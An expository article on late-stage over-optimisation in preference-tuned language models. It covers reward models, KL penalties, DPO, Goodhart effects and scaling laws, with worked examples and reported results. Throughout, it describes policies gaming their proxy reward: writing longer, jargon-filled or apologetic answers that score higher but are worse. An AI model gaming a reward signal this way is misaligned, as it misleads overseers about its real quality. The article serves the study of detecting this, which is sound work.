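# Late-Stage Over-Optimisation in Preference-Tuned Language Models: Detecting It with Win Rates and Reward Scores

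## Preference tuning and the scores used to follow it

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers to a prompt is better. It is part of post-training, which turns a model that merely continues text into one that answers questions. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, helpfulness or the merit of a story. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it alongside two other parts of post-training, supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Because people cannot judge every answer a model writes during training, training raises a substitute measure called the proxy score. This score can keep rising after the model's answers have stopped getting better, which is called over-optimisation.

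Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) recorded a clear case in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories. The model wrote two stories for each prompt, and a second 4-billion-parameter model, the judge, reasoned about them and picked one. The update then made the winning story more probable relative to the losing one. The independent measure, or gold score, came from a 32-billion-parameter model that they had trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories. This model played no part in the updates, but it had labelled the pairs used to train the judge. They saved a batch of stories every ten steps, and they converted each evaluator's verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

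Between step 320 and step 460, the judge's rating of the model rose from 1808.3 to 1971.5, while the gold rating fell from its peak of 802.8 to 501.5. The two scales have separate zero points, so only changes within each scale are meaningful. Someone watching only the judge's rating would have kept training and kept the last snapshot. Raychev and colleagues call this a divergence between proxy and reference, but they don't claim that quality as judged by people declined. They are right to be cautious, because the gold model's 79% agreement with Reddit votes was measured on held-out pairs of human-written stories, and the study did not have human raters assess the late stories.

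### From preference pairs to a reward model

The standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers gather prompts $x$ with good answers $y$ and train the model to make those answers probable. A frozen copy of this model is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$. The model being trained, called the policy $\pi_\theta$, starts as a copy of the reference model, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$.

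Next come the preference pairs. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the other, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the whole collection. To get from choices to numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

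Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a hidden number for how good the answer is, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any difference in reward to a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) reports every reward as a gain over the starting model.

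Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry rewards in different units, with one unit of $r$ equal to about 174 Elo points. In the story-writing run, the 301-point fall on the gold scale corresponds to a fitted probability of about 85% that the gold model prefers the step-320 snapshot's story to the step-460 snapshot's. On the judge's own scale, the fitted probability that the judge prefers the step-460 snapshot's story is about 72%.

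Raters cannot keep up with an algorithm that samples answers by the hundred thousand, so developers train a reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$ of its own, to predict their choices. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m_\phi)\big], \qquad m_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

where $m_\phi$ is the preferred answer's lead in score and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, in this case over the preference pairs. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Nothing in it constrains the scores of answers unlike those in $\mathcal{D}$, and the policy will soon be writing such answers. As Wang and colleagues point out, optimisation itself changes which answers turn up, and so changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. They add that users differ in what they value. A single score per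 answer can at best track an aggregate of their tastes.

### The KL penalty

A reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly PPO or GRPO, now samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

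The second term charges the policy for drifting from the reference model. KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities, taken over answers that the policy itself writes:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

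The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. At 10 nats, answers sampled from the policy are, by geometric mean, about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. A large value keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a value near zero lets it change in whatever way raises the reward model's scores.

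The KL penalty limits how far training can move the policy to raise its reward score, but it doesn't correct a bad reward model. It also penalises a useful change as much as a harmful one of the same size. Some teams leave it out. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained without a KL penalty and logged the divergence only as a diagnostic.

### DPO and its implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from a known result: for a given reward $r$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

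$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Put the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, and the reward-model loss turns into a loss on the policy:

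$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 nats and lowers the rejected answer's by 5. The difference between their implicit rewards is then 1, and the loss on that pair drops to 0.31.

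Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, grouped DPO with two related methods that keep this margin and change only the loss on it. IPO's loss is the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin is wide enough. Rafailov and colleagues also noted that without a separate reward model, it is not obvious what a DPO run over-optimises. The implicit reward is the closest thing to a proxy score in an offline run, where $\mathcal{D}$ is fixed from the start. The story-writing run was online, so the current policy generated new pairs at each update, and the judge that labelled them was the proxy.

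### Over-optimisation, overfitting and fluctuation

A falling curve on a dashboard can have several causes, and people often use one word for all of them.

Over-optimisation means that improving the proxy no longer improves the goal. Definitions differ on whether true quality must fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) limits the term to the regime where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward, while Rafailov and colleagues also count a plateau in true quality. The wider definition is more useful for deciding when to stop training, because once the gold score is flat, further steps only add drift. The story-writing run meets even the strict definition if its gold model's score is taken as the true reward. So does a run on medical questions in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), where the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 of 600 while the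 training judge's score climbed to 72%.

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking of answers is perfect, so choosing the top-scoring answer does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation makes more common. Yang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evaluators. A judge that always scores five points too high raises its whole curve by five points, so it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. They concede that a gold judge could still mislead if its errors change along with the policy, so a divergence alone does not show which of the two judges is wrong.

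Overfitting appears as a gap between scores on training data and fresh data under the same metric. For example, a reward model might pick the preferred answer in 80% of its training pairs and 72% of fresh ones, then in 95% and 66% after another pass over the data, because it has begun to memorise the training pairs. In over-optimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy does get better at the proxy objective, and the same reward model may well confirm the gain on fresh prompts. Held-out prompts can therefore reveal overfitting, but they are a poor check on over-optimisation because the fault is in the metric, so detecting it requires a different evaluator.

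An overfitted reward model can make over-optimisation worse, though, because it is a less accurate proxy for the policy to be trained against. In 2022 Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in two and trained a reward model on each half, using one to train the policy and the other to test it. Lambert recounts that at around 150,000 training samples, improvements on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the test one. The halves came from the same source, so the comparison could not have revealed any bias they shared.

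Fluctuation is movement between checkpoints without a trend. Raychev and colleagues also trained a policy with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge, and the late gold ratings of the two runs show how jumpy such numbers can be:

| Judge used in training | Gold rating, step 450 | Gold rating, step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on gold labels | 577.1 | 501.5 |
| Off the shelf | 414.3 | 542.3 |

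The trained judge's policy leads by 163 points at step 450 but trails by 41 at step 460. A comparison of the two judges at a single checkpoint could therefore have favoured either one, and Raychev and colleagues do not treat the crossover as significant. Some of the movement may come from the sampling of stories and comparisons and some from real changes in the models, but two snapshots are not enough to separate these. The earlier 301-point fall in the trained judge's run is more than twice the larger of these ten-step jumps, so noise is unlikely to explain all of it. However, this is only one run, and the fall is measured from the highest of some 47 snapshots, which was probably high partly by luck.

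### What makes a stage late

Over-optimisation is a late-stage problem, where "late" means that the policy has undergone a lot of optimisation. The step count and the number of passes over the data don't measure this well. In runs with the same 4-billion-parameter judge, the gold rating peaked around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy, while two smaller policies were near their best when recording ended at about step 460.

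Weak constraints also make over-optimisation start earlier. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts with seven values of $\beta$. Most of their loosely constrained runs performed best within the first quarter of a single epoch, then got worse as KL divergence kept growing. Stopping after one epoch, before any example repeats, therefore guards against overfitting but does not rule out over-optimisation.

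KL divergence from the reference model is often a better measure of training progress, though not a universal one. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, averaged over five random seeds, the held-out reward peaked at about 27 nats under PPO and about 39 under GRPO, with the same starting model and the same training reward. *RePO* (2025) instead tracked the average implicit-reward margin, and found that win rates for Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B peaked at an intermediate strength of its data filter. Over-optimisation does not start at a fixed value of any of these measures.

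### Reward scores and win rates

Practitioners mostly track a preference-tuning run by comparing its checkpoints' reward scores and win rates. A checkpoint's reward score is the average reward for its answers, computed with either a reward model or the policy's own implicit reward. Its win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to that of a fixed opponent.

A win rate or a reward score can serve as either the proxy or the gold measure. Rafailov and colleagues used a win rate as their gold measure, with GPT-4 choosing between the model's summary and the one in the dataset, whereas Wang and colleagues used a second reward model that was not used to update the policy. In the story-writing run, the training signal came from a judge's pairwise verdicts, so a win rate from that judge would have been a proxy score. The first thing to establish about any reported gain is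 whether the evaluator also supplied the training signal.

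## How quality rises and then falls when a reward model is optimised

A reward model's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus an error. Training on that score makes high-scoring answers more common, whether their scores are high because of quality or error. Early in a run, most of the difference between high and low scores reflects quality, so the answers improve. Once plainly bad answers are rare, the remaining ones differ less in quality, and the reward model's errors have more influence on which ones become more common.

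A reward model's mistakes tend to be worst where it has to extrapolate. Superficial signs of quality then dominate its score, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. In a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, the reward model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies.

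### A worked example with three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to compute by hand. For one prompt, the reference model writes one of three answers. True quality is the probability that the answer is acceptable. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that the preference data happened to favour.

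| Answer | Probability under the reference model | True quality | Reward | Error (reward minus quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

This reward looks good on answers that the reference model typically writes. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88, and when two answers differ, it ranks them correctly 92% of the time. It fails only on pairs that include C, which is a rare answer.

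The formula behind DPO gives the best KL-penalised policy by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling. With $\beta = 0.1$, B's weight is multiplied by $e^{(0.48-0.62)/0.1} = e^{-1.4} \approx 0.25$ relative to A's, and C's by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$. The three weights become 0.490, 0.121 and 0.024, which rescale to 77.1%, 19.0% and 3.8%. Gans works out the policy's starting point and its limit as the penalty vanishes, and the calculation above gives the rows in between.

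| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Average reward | Average true quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

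The reward rises all the way down the table. True quality rises while A replaces B, peaks near $\beta = 0.035$, and falls below its starting value once $\beta$ is less than about 0.008. The reward model is the same throughout. By the third row B has almost disappeared, so the reward can only shift the balance between A and C, and it ranks those two in the wrong order.

A short calculation locates the turning point in general. Let $t = 1/\beta$ measure how hard the optimisation pushes. For the best policy at each $t$,

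$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \operatorname{Var}_{\pi}(r), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi}(q, r)$$

where $q$ is true quality and both right-hand sides refer to answers from the current policy. A variance is never negative, so the average reward cannot fall. Quality improves only as long as reward and quality still go together among the answers that the policy writes now. A reward model's accuracy on pairs from the reference model therefore describes the start of the run, and it can be high even when the end of the run is bad.

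*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a version of this that needs no training. The total gain in quality at a given $\beta$ equals the covariance, under the reference model, between $q$ and the factor by which the optimum reweights each answer. In principle, a team could sample answers from the reference model, score them with both a proxy and a gold model, and estimate the whole curve before training. But the sample may contain too few of the answers that exploit the reward model. In the example, answer C makes up 2% of the reference model's output, so 100 samples would contain it about twice, and real answers of this kind may be far rarer.

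Quality does not always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning, using a proxy reward whose correlation with the true reward stayed near zero during training and was often negative. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. That is a loss of 14 questions, which is weak evidence on its own, but a comparison of the finished model with the starting one on 320 held-out questions gives stronger evidence: 141 questions went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also grown by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

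### Which errors make quality fall

Pure noise in the reward is not enough to make quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where the reward is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Among answers whose reward is $c$ above average, true quality is above average by

$$c \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

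If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average is about 1 point better than average. The reward overstates the improvement, but picking higher-scoring answers still improves quality. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Whether further optimisation keeps raising quality depends largely on how often the reward model makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare, then weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. This result assumes that quality is also light-tailed and has no ceiling. They also prove that if errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach arbitrarily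 high reward while staying close to the reference model and being no better than it.

For example, suppose the reference model writes some worthless answer once in 1,000 attempts and the reward model scores it 1,000. If the tuned model writes it once in 100 attempts, the average reward rises by 9 points. The KL divergence rises by only 0.014 nats, so a penalty on it hardly increases.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. In most tests the scores were roughly normally distributed, but the result was ambiguous when they fed random tokens to the larger model. They also searched for token strings whose reward from the larger model was too high. The best string was so improbable under the reference model that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about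 0.02. The KL penalty therefore protects against that sort of gibberish, and heavy tails probably don't cause the decline in quality in ordinary runs.

The remaining explanation is dependence between error and quality, and Kwa and colleagues accept that their independence assumption seems to fail in practice. Gans's example has essentially no tails, since every reward lies between 0.48 and 0.64. Quality falls there because the one overrated answer is also the worst one. Real reward models can produce this pattern by extrapolating, and Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher beyond the point where length helps, and the longest answers will then be both overrated and bad. They call this extremal Goodhart and report seeing optimised policies write very long answers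 where a short one would have been preferable.

### Measuring the curve with a synthetic gold model

Researchers had often seen quality fall under heavy optimisation, but measuring the whole curve with human raters would have required a huge number of labels. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labelled pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

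They optimised in two ways. The first was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy's weights fixed. The policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt, and they keep the answer the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence from the reference model is then $\log n - (n-1)/n$, about 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, and they set the KL penalty to zero in most of these runs.

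With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, and with gold scores shifted so that the reference model scores zero, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ how strongly the reward model's failures reduce it later. Gao and colleagues suggest that extremal errors account for most of $b$, and that regressional noise makes the gold score rise more slowly at first than the proxy score. This is their interpretation of the fit, and they ran no experiment that separates the two kinds of error.

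They chose the formulas by trying several, so it matters whether the formulas also fit new data. They settled on the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula has infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right at the start of a run. Neither formula describes the proxy score, and they found no satisfactory fit for it.

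The peaks follow from setting the derivatives to zero. For best-of-$n$, $a - 2bd = 0$ gives

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $a - b\log d - b$, so

$$d^* = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = d^*\Big(a - b\Big(\frac{a}{b} - 1\Big)\Big) = b\,d^*$$

Take a reinforcement-learning run with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$. The peak is at $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and its height is $0.4 \times 4.48 \approx 1.79$. The rest of the curve looks like this:

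| KL (nats) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.66 | 1.11 | 0 |

The gold score stays within 8% of its peak between 10 and 40 nats, so a team that misses the best checkpoint by a moderate amount loses little, and a few noisy measurements will not find the peak exactly. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, which makes $d$ roughly proportional to steps. If the peak in this example came at step 100, this range would run from about step 71 to step 141, and the policy would be back to its starting quality by about step 272.

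The peak's position is also very sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and increases its height by 25%. Small differences between reward models can therefore greatly change when to stop optimising.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher and later peaks. In the reinforcement-learning fits, Gao and colleagues could hold $a$ constant across all reward-model sizes, while $b$ fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size hardly beat chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

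Policy size had little effect on where performance peaked in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and had less to gain, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This evidence is slim because they tried only two policy sizes. It also seems to conflict with the story-writing runs of Raychev and colleagues, in which the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at a much earlier step than the 4-billion-parameter one. The difference between counting steps and measuring KL divergence doesn't explain the conflict, since Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved less per step. The two studies also used different training methods, and a stopping point found for a small policy may not carry over to a large one.

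The finding most at odds with common practice is that the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score at that divergence. Its effect resembled early stopping, because the policy moved more slowly along the same curve of gold score against KL divergence and settled at some point on it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on hyperparameters. If it holds, a penalty still helps keep a run from going too far, but it won't improve the best checkpoint.

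KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to improve and to over-optimise. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar inefficiency with newer algorithms. On a safety task and a summarisation task, they compared each method with the highest reward attainable at a given KL divergence. Best-of-$n$ came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO were well below it, so some of the drift in a reinforcement-learning run evidently does not increase reward.

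In the same paper, Monteiro Paes and colleagues dispute the earlier finding that reward grows like $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. They prove that the exact gain is $\beta$ times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the policy to the reference model and one in the opposite direction. They say this disproves the square-root law, but that claim is too strong. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, their formula gives a gain of exactly $\tau\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$, so the law is correct in that case and an approximation in others. Their result also does not contradict the finding that the gold score rises and then falls. They show that the shortfall from optimising a proxy instead of the gold reward grows as the proxy's error increases and as the penalty weakens, and that averaging several reward models reduces it.

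How far to trust a gold model is a separate matter. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-$n$ answers to a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as chosen by a 12-million-parameter proxy:

| $n$ | Answer picked by the proxy | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picks the right answer, a sponge, at $n = 10$, but at larger $n$ it picks a tornado, which the gold model rightly scores lower. But the gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues point out that single questions are much noisier than averages, and one riddle doesn't discredit the study. It does show the design's main limitation, which they acknowledge: the experiment captures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what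 people want. Rafailov and colleagues later found that the same curve fits win rates in DPO-type training, which gives some reassurance that it isn't peculiar to reward-model scores.

### How far the preference data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of preference data size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes one, in which the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Here $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and $K$ is the KL budget, the most that the policy may diverge from the reference model.

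Their mathematical model treats each possible answer as having its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. Any given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability $p$. The reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards. Whatever the training method, a policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and stays within $K$ nats can then gain at most

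$$\Delta \le \tau\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

This bound combines a limit from the budget with a limit from the data. With normal rewards, a budget of $K$ nats limits the gain to $\tau\sqrt{2K}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. The policy can at best pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ answers it has evidence on, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws grows only as $\tau\sqrt{2\log N}$.

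Suppose $M = 300{,}000$ and $p = 0.01$. Then the bound stops rising once the KL budget reaches $\log(1 + 2pM) = \log 6{,}001 \approx 8.7$ nats, where it is about $4.2\,\tau$. Ten times as much data moves this threshold to 11.0 nats but raises the bound's maximum by only 12%, since $\sqrt{11.0/8.7} \approx 1.12$. Here $p$ represents how well comparisons made on one prompt carry over to others. Its value is illustrative, and nobody has measured it for a real dataset. With $p = 0.001$ and $M = 300{,}000$, the threshold would be 6.4 nats.

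Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable dataset, reference policy and reward model can achieve a gain of the same order, but with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$. For very large datasets, the square roots of these logarithms differ by a factor of at most about 1.4. With the numbers above, however, $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ is only about 2.0, and the theory does not establish whether more optimisation helps between 2.0 and 8.7 nats. Their recommendation to set the budget near $\log(pM)$ therefore describes how budgets should grow with data but does not give a usable number for a particular run.

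In the experiments, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ selection reached at any $n$. A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted these peaks well. With noiseless labels, $R^2$, the share of variation that the curve accounts for, was 0.992 for the smallest proxy, 0.989 for the middle one and 0.972 for the largest. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, $R^2$ was between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller proxies. The results were almost the same when they reweighted the answers to match an ideal KL-penalised policy.

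These fits are convincing evidence that returns to data diminish fast. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.571 and 0.803 respectively for the smallest proxy. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over plain $\log M$ is weaker. For the same proxy, $\log M$ reached an $R^2$ of 0.990, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The two curves are hard to tell apart on ten points because both bend gently, each has two free coefficients, and $\log M$ only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 over this range. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the statistical tests do favour $\sqrt{\log M}$.

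Two features of the set-up limit how far its results apply to training runs. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They only selected among answers that the reference model had already written, and best-of-$n$ stopped at $n = 8{,}192$, or about 8 nats. Reinforcement learning can go much further and produce answers that the reference model would almost never write, for which a reward model has the least relevant training data. They also used the gold model to locate each peak, which a team without one cannot do.

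The theorem also does not prove that quality declines. It bounds the gain in quality, and the bound stops rising beyond $\log(1+2pM)$ nats, but a policy whose quality stays level satisfies it just as well as one whose quality falls. In the construction that Aouad and colleagues use to show what is achievable, quality never falls. The reward model there gives each answer its expected gold reward given the data, so an answer with no evidence for or against it gets an average score, and the policy's expected gold reward always equals its expected proxy reward. This is not over-optimisation under the strict definition the paper adopts. Limited data can explain why a run stops improving, but for quality to fall, the reward model must also score some poor answers above better ones, as it does with answer C, and training must make those poor answers more common.

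## When the decline begins in DPO and similar methods

In the runs described so far, a reward model overrated answers that the policy had started to write. This seems impossible in an offline DPO run, because the policy writes no answers during training and no separate model scores any. Training is closer to ordinary classification, in which the model learns to tell the preferred answer in each pair from the rejected one. One would expect the model to improve until it had learned what it could from the pairs, and then to level off.

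Win rates still rise and then fall with DPO and similar methods. Rafailov and colleagues first measured this systematically in 2024, and later work has tracked the decline over more epochs and in newer models.

### Win rates against KL divergence

Their summarisation runs used three models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on example summaries, then trained it on about 92,000 preference pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC. They ran each combination of model and method for one epoch at each of seven values of $\beta$, making 63 runs. GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's summary with the dataset's for each of 256 held-out posts, seeing the two in random order.

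As the constraint was loosened and KL divergence grew, win rates for all three methods rose and then fell. A Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, showed a similar pattern under DPO and SLiC, so the pattern is not limited to Pythia or to summarisation.

The loosely constrained runs peaked about a quarter of the way through the epoch, after about 180 updates of 128 pairs each. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 updates, so the policy was at its best soon after warmup ended. The peak could lie somewhat earlier or later, because only a few evenly spaced checkpoints were available. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a small difference between two neighbouring checkpoints means little. The evidence for an early decline is that it recurs across many runs.

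At the same values of $\beta$, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model drifted much further from its reference model than the larger ones, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to decline. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models gave later and higher peaks, while policy size barely moved the peak. A model trained with DPO is both policy and reward model, so the Pythia results fit the reward-model finding, even though they look at odds with the policy-size one.

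IPO declined less than DPO. It ended at a lower KL divergence for the same $\beta$, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. A likely reason is that DPO's loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin between the two implicit rewards widens, whereas IPO's loss is smallest at a margin of 1. If a pair always carries the same label, DPO training can keep widening the margin indefinitely, whatever the value of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, an IPO policy reaches a margin of 1 once the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so even IPO allows large changes to the policy when $\beta$ is small.

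SLiC complicates this explanation. Its hinge loss also stops rewarding wider margins once the margin passes 1, yet its runs declined much as DPO's did. Unlike the hinge loss, IPO's loss rises again beyond its target and pulls the margin back. Under the hinge loss, a margin above 1 can keep growing as updates for other pairs change the shared weights. Rafailov and colleagues did not test whether this difference accounts for the gap between IPO and SLiC.

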